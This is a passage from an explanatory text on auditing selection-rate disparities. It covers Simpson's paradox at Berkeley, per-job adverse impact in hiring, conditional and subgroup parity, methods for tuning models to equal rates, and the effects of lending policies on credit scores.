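In general, parity makes the right correction only when ν equals 1 minus the ratio of the recorded base rates, here 1 − 0.375/0.5 = 25%. Trusting the labels means assuming that ν is zero. Instead of relying on either assumption, a lender can re-examine a random sample of B's 250 recorded defaults. If 20% of the sample turn out to be only short delays, about 50 repayers are mislabelled, and parity would be about right. If 5% do, about 12 are mislabelled, and most of the gap is real.

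## Overall rates, separate jobs and subgroups

Like biased labels, pooling can make a gap between groups misleading, and it can do so even when every record is correct. A group's overall selection rate is an average over all the jobs, departments or loan products its members applied for. Comparing these averages can show a gap that exists in no single job, department or product, or hide large gaps in some of them.

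### Berkeley's graduate admissions

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined 12,763 applications to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women, a parity ratio of 0.78. If it had admitted the same number of applicants at equal rates, 277 more women would have got in, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

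Each department chose its own students, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, 26 fewer in total. Six had admitted significantly fewer men, 64 fewer in total. Figures for the six largest departments, which received about a third of the applications, show how the overall gap arose:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
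|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

Just over half of the men applied to departments A or B, which admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants, but only 7% of the women applied to either. The rest applied to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when the data are split into groups.

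One way to remove the effect is to give both sexes the same mix of departments. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, weighted each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants. The weighted average was 39% for men and 43% for women. Department A accounts for the whole difference, since without it both averages are 33%.

Bickel and colleagues made a similar adjustment for the entire university. They multiplied the number of women who applied to each department by that department's overall admission rate and added up the results. This gave 1,433 expected admissions, but the university admitted 1,493 women, 60 more than expected. A difference that large in either direction would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000. In the four previous years, the difference ranged from 4 fewer women than expected to 25 more, which chance could easily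 explain.

A total of this kind can still hide discrimination if departments favour different sexes. The researchers illustrated this with two invented departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". If the first admitted 50 fewer women than expected and the second 50 more, the adjusted difference would be zero, even though the first strongly favoured men and the second strongly favoured women.

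### One vendor and 1,746 positions

Pooling exaggerated one group's disadvantage at Berkeley, but it can also conceal a disadvantage, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They studied pymetrics, which screens job applicants by how they play online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and employers are unlikely to consider the others.

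The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. In the pooled data, every racial group's recommendation rate was at least 80% of the highest. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had reached the same result. But US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact against a group if it met two conditions:

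1. The group's recommendation rate was below 80% of the rate of the most recommended group for that position.
2. The difference was statistically significant, with a z of at least 1.96 in the usual test for two proportions.

They tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to a chosen level, in this case 5%. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. With 100 tests, the threshold for the tenth smallest p-value is 10/100 × 0.05 = 0.005. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

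| | Pooled rate | Ratio to white rate | Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | Positions with adverse impact, corrected | Group's applications sent to those positions (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1 | 17 of 877 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 46 of 748 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 75 of 883 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
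| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 136 of 772 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

The researchers could test 772 of the 1,746 positions, and 82 of those (10.6%) had adverse impact against Black applicants. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to these 82 positions, a quarter of all their applications, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one.

The gaps at these positions were large, averaging 29 percentage points. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most recommended group, 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications would have succeeded. Closing the gaps would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the white rate. The pooled ratio of 0.90 therefore combines severe disparities at some positions with much better results at others. Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In computing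 and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact against them.

A significant difference at a position doesn't rule out a true ratio above 0.8. But the 82 positions received an average of 488 applications from Black applicants, and sampling error is unlikely to explain many gaps of 29 points in groups of that size.

Missing data on race is a bigger limitation. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants their race, and 60% of applicants have none recorded. Bommasani and colleagues did not estimate the missing values, and they expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact because the figures omit many affected applicants and positions where too few people reported their race. This is plausible for the totals, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if the applicants who stated their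 race differ from those who didn't. Many applicants also lived in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no legal role.

Even correct rates for every position would not show whether the same people are rejected each time. About 10% of applicants who applied to four positions received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, which is the average, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. In an earlier study, Kline and colleagues sent fictitious CVs to 108 large US companies, and the number of CVs rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. However, they had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Some of the repeated rejections at pymetrics may therefore reflect differences in how well people suited the jobs, which the data can't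 show.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position. New York City's guidance on its required bias audits appears to do the opposite, since its example merges data from several employers.

### Stages of selection and the applicant pool

Hiring usually involves several decisions, and pooling them can hide a disparity, just as pooling jobs can. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that finds candidates for employers. When an employer sends the agency a vacancy, an analyst translates the requirements into filters and keywords, searches the commercial platform TalentClue, and shortlists candidates from the results. The employer then interviews them and makes the final choice.

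The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which means that their hiring rate was about 0.93 times the men's. The difference was not statistically significant. The shortlisting rates were less equal:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
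|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women and men can be hired at nearly equal rates despite unequal shortlisting, because the final hiring rate is the shortlisting rate multiplied by the rate at which employers hire shortlisted candidates. If women's shortlisting rate is 0.786 times men's, the final rates will still be equal if employers hire shortlisted women 1/0.786 = 1.27 times as often as shortlisted men. Better results for women in other types of job could also offset the gap. Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist, so the audit can't establish which of these happened, and the hiring figures are weaker evidence than the shortlisting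 figures.

The agency also treated women and men differently at an earlier stage, when it matched candidates to vacancies. It matched women to vacancies with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Women's matches were lower-paid in 15 of 20 sectors, so the gap did not arise only because women and men worked in different sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, so a matched woman was less than half as likely as a matched man to be shortlisted.

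Pooling the years also hides a change over time. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. The lower overall rate explains part of the narrowing, but the ratio between the two groups' rates probably improved too, from roughly 0.7 to 0.87, assuming that about half of the candidates were women in both years.

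Several gaps in the data make these results hard to interpret:

- 24% of the records don't state the candidate's gender.
- There is no information on qualifications, skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare similarly qualified women and men.
- The agency did not record the analysts' search terms or the profiles that the platform left out, and TalentClue did not disclose how it ranks candidates.
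- Many records seem to lack a salary band. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.9%, which is higher than their rate in any of the three bands.
- One candidate can appear in many pairings. The significance tests treat these as independent, so they overstate the strength of the evidence.

The audit therefore shows where selection rates differed but can't separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the candidates themselves.

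A parity ratio also leaves out anyone who never enters the applicant pool. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data contain none of them. A group without candidates has no selection rate, so its absence can't lower the ratio. The agency may have failed to reach older people, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. Galdón-Clavell found the problem by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. This check is rough, because the labour force includes people who don't want the jobs on offer or aren't qualified for them, but it can reveal exclusion that happens before selection.

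### Conditional demographic parity

Comparing men and women within each Berkeley department is an example of conditional demographic parity. This criterion requires equal selection rates among people who share a stated legitimate characteristic R:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, R = r) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, R = r) for all groups a and b and every value r.

Like ordinary demographic parity, it needs no ground-truth labels, but the auditor has to know R for each person. Suppose that the lender from the earlier examples offers secured and unsecured loans:

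| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Secured loans | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Unsecured loans | 60 of 200 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| Both | 300 of 600 (50%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) |

The overall parity ratio is still 0.75, but the model satisfies conditional demographic parity with respect to loan type. The whole gap arises because group B applies more often for unsecured loans.

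Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a related measure as evidence for European courts in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020). They compare a group's share of refused applicants with its share of approved ones, and there is a disparity against the group if its share of the refused is larger. For the lender, group B makes up 45.5% of refused applicants and 33.3% of approved ones, a disparity of 12.1 percentage points. For conditional demographic disparity, the auditor calculates both shares separately for each value of R. Group B makes up 20% of both approved and refused applicants for secured loans, and 60% of both for unsecured loans, so the conditional disparity is zero.

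The auditor can summarise many departments or products by averaging the differences within each one, weighted by the number of applicants. In Berkeley's six largest departments combined, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones, a disparity of 14 points. The weighted average within departments is about −2 points, a small disparity against men.

Wachter and colleagues intended the measure to show the size of a disparity, without a threshold for passing or failing. They wanted to give judges consistent evidence without replacing their judgement, because European courts assess discrimination case by case. They also warn against searching every combination of characteristics for a disparity, because an unbiased system would often show one somewhere by chance. They attribute the fluctuations between Berkeley's departments to chance too, but this is doubtful for department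 A, where the 20-point difference has a z-score of 4.1.

### When the conditioning variable carries discrimination

The hardest part is choosing R. In the lending example, group B's members may have preferred unsecured loans, perhaps because fewer of them owned a home. Or the lender's staff may have steered them away from secured loans. The table would look the same in both cases, but in the second case conditional parity would hide the discrimination by treating its result as a legitimate difference. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would need other evidence, such as records of which loan each person first asked about.

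The Barcelona audit has the same problem. Comparing women and men within a salary band shows the unequal shortlisting, but not that the agency had matched women to lower-paid vacancies. Analysts did that matching, so the salary band is partly a result of the process being audited.

At Berkeley, applicants chose their own departments, so comparing admission rates within each department is a reasonable way to test whether admissions committees discriminated. This assumes that the men and women who applied to a department were equally qualified, which Bickel and colleagues did not test. They noted that the departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, and they thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields with less funding and worse job prospects, so they did not conclude that the overall gap was harmless. The comparison can show that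 the committees did not cause the gap, but the women who were turned away still had fewer places to compete for.

Adding conditions makes parity easier to satisfy. If R includes every input to the model and group membership isn't one of them, people with the same R always get the same decision. Every such model would pass, even one that rejects people by postcode to avoid a racial group. An auditor should therefore condition only on characteristics that are relevant to the decision and that the organisation did not assign, and should also report the unconditional rates.

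### Subgroups

Equal selection rates for women and men, and for Black and white applicants, don't guarantee equal rates for Black women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues called this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). Suppose a model shortlists half of an employer's 1,000 applicants:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 (30%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
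| White | 220 of 400 (55%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| All | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The parity ratio is 1 for both sex and race, but Black women are less than half as likely to be shortlisted as Black men. Because Black women are a small group, a slightly higher rate for white women is enough to make the overall rate for women equal to the rate for men.

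Such exact cancellation is unusual, but moderate disadvantages can also add up. If the model shortlists 50% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of Black men and 32% of Black women, and the four groups are the same size, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.80, and so is the ratio of Black candidates' rate to white candidates'. The ratio of Black women's rate to white men's is 0.64. Lee and colleagues note that equal rates in every combination guarantee equal rates for each characteristic separately.

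Kearns and colleagues therefore extended parity to a large collection of subgroups, C. In the form given by *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the selection rate inside each subgroup c may differ from the rate outside it by at most ε:

max over c in C of |P(Ŷ = 1 | c(A) = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | c(A) = 0)| ≤ ε,

where c(A) is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. In the table above, the rate is 30% for Black women and 52% for all the others, so ε would have to be at least 0.22.

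Checking a few combinations is easy, but their number grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five racial groups and five age bands make 50 combinations, which an auditor could merge into about 10¹⁵ subgroups. Kearns and colleagues showed that finding the worst subgroup is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the machine learning problem of finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance. No known efficient method works in every case, though standard learning algorithms often do well in practice.

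Checking only one characteristic can miss much of the adverse impact, as the pymetrics data show. Very few positions had adverse impact against women as a whole, and these received 0.6% of women's applications. Positions with adverse impact against Black women received 44% of Black women's applications, compared with 26% for all Black applicants. Part of the increase comes from a stricter comparison, because Bommasani and colleagues measured each combination of sex and race against the most recommended combination. In Barcelona, the gap between women and men was largest at ages 46 to 55, where the agency shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

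Sample size is the main obstacle to measuring subgroup selection rates. To measure a rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 384 people from the subgroup. If Black women make up 10% of applicants, the auditor needs about 3,840 applicants in total. If Black women over 55 make up 1%, the total rises to about 38,400. With 1,000 applicants divided equally among 50 subgroups, each subgroup would have 20 people and a margin of error of about 22 points.

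A very large disparity can show up even in a small subgroup. Barcelona Activa shortlisted non-binary candidates in 10 of 285 pairings, or 3.5%, compared with 11.9% for men. The 95% interval is about 2% to 6%, so even its upper end is about half the men's rate. But the 285 pairings may represent far fewer people, and Galdón-Clavell treats the result as indicative.

An organisation can also hide a disparity by dividing its applicants into subgroups so small that no difference is statistically significant. Wachter and colleagues describe a similar "divide and conquer" tactic against a test, used by some European courts, of whether a protected group makes up most of the people a rule disadvantages. A company could split the disadvantaged women by ethnicity until no subgroup was a majority. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the subgroups before seeing the results and also reporting the rates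 for the larger groups.

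## Tuning a model to equal selection rates

A lender can measure its parity ratio without repayment records, so it can easily adjust its decisions on new applicants until the ratio reaches 1. However, the data used for this adjustment don't show which decisions are wrong or what happens to the additional people the lender approves.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

The simplest adjustment is a form of post-processing, which changes how the lender uses the model's scores but not the model itself. The lender currently approves 300 of group A's 600 applicants and 150 of group B's 400. To approve 45% of each group instead, it ranks the applicants within each group by score and approves the top 270 in A and the top 180 in B. If several applicants tie at the cut-off, it picks among them at random.

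Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, prove that separate cut-offs are the most profitable way to satisfy parity if expected profit rises with the score. They also show which common rate is best. In the running example, raising the rate by one percentage point adds six loans in A and four in B. If a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns, a loan to someone with a chance ρ of repaying earns 7ρ − 6 on average, measured in good loans. The lender should stop when the ten extra loans together earn nothing:

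6(7ρ_A − 6) + 4(7ρ_B − 6) = 0, or 0.6ρ_A + 0.4ρ_B = 6/7.

Under parity, if the last person approved in group A has an 89% chance of repaying, the last person approved in group B has a chance of about 81%. Without parity, both would have an 86% chance, which is the lender's break-even point. The lender needs only scores and group membership to equalise selection rates, but it needs past repayment records to know these chances and choose the best rate.

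Setting a separate cut-off for each group equalises selection rates for one decision, whereas Feng and colleagues adjust the scores themselves so that any later cut-off also gives equal rates. Their method replaces each person's score with its rank within the group, then converts the ranks back to scores on one common scale. The scale that minimises squared error is the average of the groups' scores at each rank, weighted by group size. For example, if A makes up 60% of people and B 40%, and the 70th percentile is 0.90 in A and 0.80 in B, everyone at that rank gets 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.86. For some other measures of error, such as absolute error, there is generally no such formula, and the scale must be estimated from labelled data.

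Both methods need each applicant's group at decision time. They can also give two applicants with the same original score different results because of their group, which creates a legal risk.

### Post-processing when the group is unknown

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, developed a method that doesn't use group membership at the moment of decision. They designed it for numerical predictions, such as a student's average grade, but it also extends to classification. It has four steps:

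1. Use labelled data to train one model that predicts the outcome and another that estimates the probability of belonging to each group. Both use only the ordinary features.
2. Restrict the final predictions to a grid of evenly spaced values. Parity then requires every group to receive each value at the same rate as the whole population, within a chosen tolerance.
3. Go through unlabelled cases one at a time, adjusting a price for each combination of value and group. If a group receives a value too often, its price rises for people who probably belong to that group.
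4. Draw each person's final prediction at random, with higher probabilities for values that are cheap and close to the original prediction.

The third step doesn't require knowing anyone's actual group. If B makes up 40% of the population, someone with a 60% probability of belonging to B counts 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times towards B's rate. This is the weighted estimator used in audits without group data, and it works here because the group model's inputs include every feature that the predictions depend on.

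With T unlabelled cases, the method has guaranteed bounds on the violation of parity beyond the tolerance and on the loss of accuracy compared with the best fair predictor. Both bounds shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many cases halve them. They are looser when a group is small, because they also grow with the square root of Σ(1 − p)/p, where p is each group's share of the population. This sum is 2.2 for groups of 60% and 40% and 19 for groups of 95% and 5%, so the more uneven population needs about nine times as many cases for the same bounds.

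Unlabelled cases can't correct errors in the two models from the first step, and those errors add their own terms to the bound. Because of the random draw, two people with identical features can also get different predictions.

### Four ways to adjust a language model

Language models can make predictions from a table if someone writes each row out as text, for example "age: 38; education: HS-grad". They need little or no training data for this, so their users may have very few labels. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, tested four ways to make such predictions more equal between women and men:

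- **Optimised instructions.** A language model wrote a one-sentence fairness instruction to add to the prompt, saw the resulting selection rates, and tried again, for 100 rounds.
- **Soft prompts.** Instead of words, the researchers tuned 50 numerical vectors at the start of the prompt, with a penalty on the gap between women's and men's rates. The model's own earlier predictions served as labels.
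- **Chosen examples.** The prompt included similar people of the same sex, again labelled with the model's own predictions. The researchers varied the share of positive examples separately for women and men, in 36 combinations.
- **Self-refinement.** The model predicted 40 cases at a time. If the rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, it changed the predictions of people near the borderline.

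The models were Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude Sonnet, all current in 2024 but long outdated now. The four datasets were Adult and ACS Income (whether someone earns over $50,000), ACS Coverage (whether someone has public health insurance) and German Credit. The researchers used 50 labelled examples to compare the accuracy of different prompts, and measured parity on the test set. They also reported an equalized-odds ratio, which compares error rates between the sexes and is 1 when they are equal.

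The table shows some of the results for the first three methods, before and after the change.

| Model and method | Dataset | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalized-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, instruction | Adult | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.51 → 0.95 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| Mistral, instruction | Adult | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| Mistral, examples | Adult | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.93 | 0.43 → 0.68 |
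| Mistral, examples | ACS Income | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.86 → 0.99 | 0.89 → 0.59 |
| Mixtral, examples | ACS Income | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.76 |
| Mistral, soft prompt | ACS Coverage | 0.67 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.92 | 0.26 → 0.88 |

An optimised instruction nearly doubled Mixtral's parity ratio on Adult but barely changed its equalized-odds ratio. On ACS Income, chosen examples brought Mistral almost to exact parity but made its error rates much less equal. The two measures can diverge when base rates differ. Across the four datasets, instructions and examples raised the equalized-odds ratio in 12 of 16 comparisons for Mistral and Mixtral. Three of the four declines occurred on ACS Income, where both models started with fairly equal error rates. An auditor looking only at parity ratios would have counted those three cases as improvements.

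An instruction's wording did not reliably predict its effect. Telling Mistral to predict with equal probability for men and women on Adult lowered its parity ratio from 0.36 without instructions to 0.31. Some successful instructions favoured one sex. The best one for Llama 3 8B on German Credit was to give women the "good" label at a rate at least 10% higher than men in the same types of job. Choosing examples for the prompts also treats the sexes differently, since women's prompts can contain a larger share of positive cases than men's. These methods are therefore similar to using separate cut-offs for men and women, although nobody sets a cut-off.

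Self-refinement had the clearest cost in accuracy:

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalized-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Adult | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.53 → 0.89 | 0.59 → 0.89 |
| | German Credit | 0.58 → 0.56 | 0.85 → 0.92 | 0.61 → 0.78 |
| | ACS Coverage | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.64 |
| | ACS Income | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet | Adult | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.74 |
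| | German Credit | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.89 → 0.66 |
| | ACS Coverage | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.77 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.61 |
| | ACS Income | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.88 |

Parity improved most on Adult, but accuracy there fell by six or seven points. About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so predicting that for everyone would have been more accurate than either refined model. On ACS Coverage, both models moved further from parity.

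Small batches are one problem with this method. If a batch contains 20 women and 20 men, and the model selects 25% of each sex in the long run, the rates will still differ by more than 15 points in about one batch in five. The model then changes some predictions to correct a gap that arose by chance. Whether it changes a person's prediction depends on who else is in the batch, and Cherepanova and colleagues acknowledge that similar people may not get similar predictions.

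They recommend optimised instructions and chosen examples for general use. For comparison, they trained CatBoost, a conventional model, on 50 labelled examples with a parity constraint. Its parity ratios ranged from 0.57 on Adult to 0.85 on ACS Income, so with this few labels the language models usually came closer to parity.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

The parity ratios for the first three methods are probably too high, because Cherepanova and colleagues used the same test set to choose the prompts and to report the results. They tried many versions, and if any had a parity ratio of at least 0.9, the results table shows the one among those with the best accuracy on the 50 labelled examples. Some versions will have passed that threshold by luck.

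Suppose an instruction makes a model select 25% of men and 21.25% of women in the long run, a true ratio of 0.85. On a test set of 500 men and 500 women, the measured ratio has about a 14% chance of being 0.95 or higher. If a researcher tests 100 such instructions, an average of 14 will reach 0.95 by luck, and any of those the researcher reports will tend to fall back towards 0.85 on new applicants. How much this inflates the published figures is unknown. Large jumps such as 0.51 to 0.95 can't be mostly luck, but the difference between 0.93 and 0.99 could be.

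A held-out unlabelled set removes this optimism. The researcher chooses the prompt on one set of people, then calculates the ratio once on a different set. Chzhen and colleagues divided their data this way, using 40% with labels to train the models, 40% without labels for the adjustment, and the last 20% for testing. For parity, the extra set needs no labels. But if the researcher changes the prompt after seeing a disappointing ratio, the held-out set becomes part of the selection, and the researcher needs a new one.

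Accuracy is harder to check. With 50 labelled examples and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is 12 points either way, so a prompt that doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on those examples could still reduce it considerably.

### Later methods

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, consider instructions and examples promising but inconsistent, partly because models are sensitive to phrasing. When an instruction fails, the user of a closed model such as GPT-4o can only try another. For parity, they instead use the language model to estimate each person's probability of a positive outcome and of belonging to each group. They then train a small conventional classifier on these estimates under a parity constraint. The classifier doesn't need group data for the people it later decides about, but training it requires labelled examples, and avoiding that requirement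 is the main attraction of tuning to parity.

The experiments covered GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 3 on five datasets, three of them tabular. When training data were scarce, the method outperformed fair classifiers trained directly on the tables.

A tabular foundation model learns from many tables in advance and can then predict outcomes for a new table without further training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the adjustment earlier, during this initial training, by training the model to predict labels while making it harder for a second predictor to work out people's group. On 120 tasks from US census data and 12 others, this improved demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, with competitive accuracy. The experiments used a deliberately small model, so they don't establish how well the approach works at full size.

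### When equal lending lowers credit scores

Repaying a loan makes a borrower more creditworthy, while defaulting lowers their score and may make the next loan harder to get. Liu and colleagues therefore asked what happens to a group's average credit score after a lender equalises approval rates across groups.

In their simulation, repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. A loan to someone who repays with probability ρ changes their score by 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) on average, which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. Scores don't change for people the lender refuses.

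Suppose a group has five equal parts, whose members' chances of repaying are 90%, 75%, 55%, 35% and 20%. The lender approves the safest applicants first.

| Share of the group approved | Chance of repaying in the last part added | Average change for those added | Average change for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +18.8 | +14.3 |
| 60% | 55% | −26.3 | +9.0 |
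| 80% | 35% | −71.3 | −5.3 |

If a default costs the lender four times what a good loan earns, the lender breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. Without a parity requirement, it approves only the 20% of the group most likely to repay. A requirement that raises the approval rate to 40% helps the group. At 60%, the group still gains, but less than without the requirement, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At an approval rate of 80%, the group's average score falls, which they call active harm.

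They prove that parity causes active harm under two conditions:

1. Approving the disadvantaged group at the rate the lender would choose for the other group would lower the disadvantaged group's average score.
2. The disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population.

The second condition matters because the larger group has more influence on the most profitable common rate. In the earlier calculation, B made up 40% of applicants, and its last approved member had an 81% chance of repaying. If B made up only 10% and A's last approved member still had an 89% chance, B's last approved member would have a 56% chance. That is below two-thirds, so the loan would on average hurt that borrower.

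Liu and colleagues then applied the model to the 2003 US credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a good loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while the profit-maximising and equal opportunity policies did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered the average, because the bank was more cautious with everyone and the common approval rate was lower.

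Equal opportunity can cause harm where parity brings improvement, and it can even lead the lender to approve fewer members of the disadvantaged group than it would without any constraint. Parity never reduces approvals for that group if the lender would otherwise approve a smaller share of it than of the other group. Parity is also less likely to cause harm if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because some of the people approved are then more likely to repay than the lender thinks.

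The scores in this simulation are real, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the model covers only one round of lending. Results can differ over repeated rounds. In the simulations in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), parity temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. Which policy does best depends on where the groups start.

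In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) used the same credit data to ask whether a fairer policy could also benefit the lender financially once its first decisions had changed people's scores. They compared two aims, reducing the worse-off group's refusal rate and equalising the groups' refusal rates (demographic parity), and varied the weight given to each against the lender's losses.

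Under the first aim, the lender did better by lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and leaving the cut-off for white applicants unchanged. Some of the extra borrowers repaid and became better customers. Equalising selection rates also raised the cut-off for white applicants, from about 600 to as much as 700, and the lender lost good borrowers in that larger group. Its losses after deployment were lowest when it gave parity no weight.

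A lender's later accuracy can also be misleading. In an extreme version of the simulation, scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the lender put more weight on fairness, Black applicants became less likely to repay. Yet over part of the range, the lender's decisions became more accurate, because borrowers who had defaulted now had scores low enough for the lender to refuse them correctly.

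Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the parity constraint and choosing the approval rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example with five parts, that rate is 40% if the lender can afford it. For each person in the second part, the lender would lose an amount equal to a quarter of its profit on a good loan. But to find this rate, the lender has to predict who will repay and how a loan will affect each applicant's score, which it can't learn from unlabelled applicants.

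## What a gap in selection rates shows about discrimination

A parity ratio describes only the results of decisions, so an auditor who wants to infer from it whether a model discriminates has to assume something about how the decisions were made. The usual assumptions are often false. A model that ignores group membership can still select two groups at very different rates, and a model can penalise one group even when the selection rates are equal.

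### Two inferences

"The rates differ, so the model discriminates" is valid only if a model that treated everyone alike would select each group at the same rate. That requires equally qualified applicants. Suppose an employer's model shortlists 70% of the applicants who could do the job and 20% of those who couldn't, whatever their group:

| | Group A shortlisted | Group B shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
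| Could do the job | 252 of 360 (70%) | 98 of 140 (70%) |
| Could not do the job | 48 of 240 (20%) | 52 of 260 (20%) |
| All | 300 of 600 (50%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) |

The parity ratio is 0.75, but equally qualified people have the same chance in both groups. The gap arises because 60% of A's applicants could do the job, compared with 35% of B's. This may reflect only who applied. For example, current staff may have recommended most of A's applicants and left out the weak ones, while B's applicants answered an advertisement. (The table also assumes that the employer's records of who can do the job are accurate, which biased labels would undermine.)

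"The rates are equal, so the model does not discriminate" is valid only if a penalty against a group would always leave it with a lower rate. But a group's better qualifications can offset the penalty. Suppose the employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 70 on a test, and group B does better on it:

| Test score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80–89 | 120 | 200 |
| 70–79 | 180 | 120 |
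| 60–69 | 300 | 80 |
| Shortlisted on their actual scores | 300 of 600 (50%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Shortlisted if B's members lose ten points | 300 of 600 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

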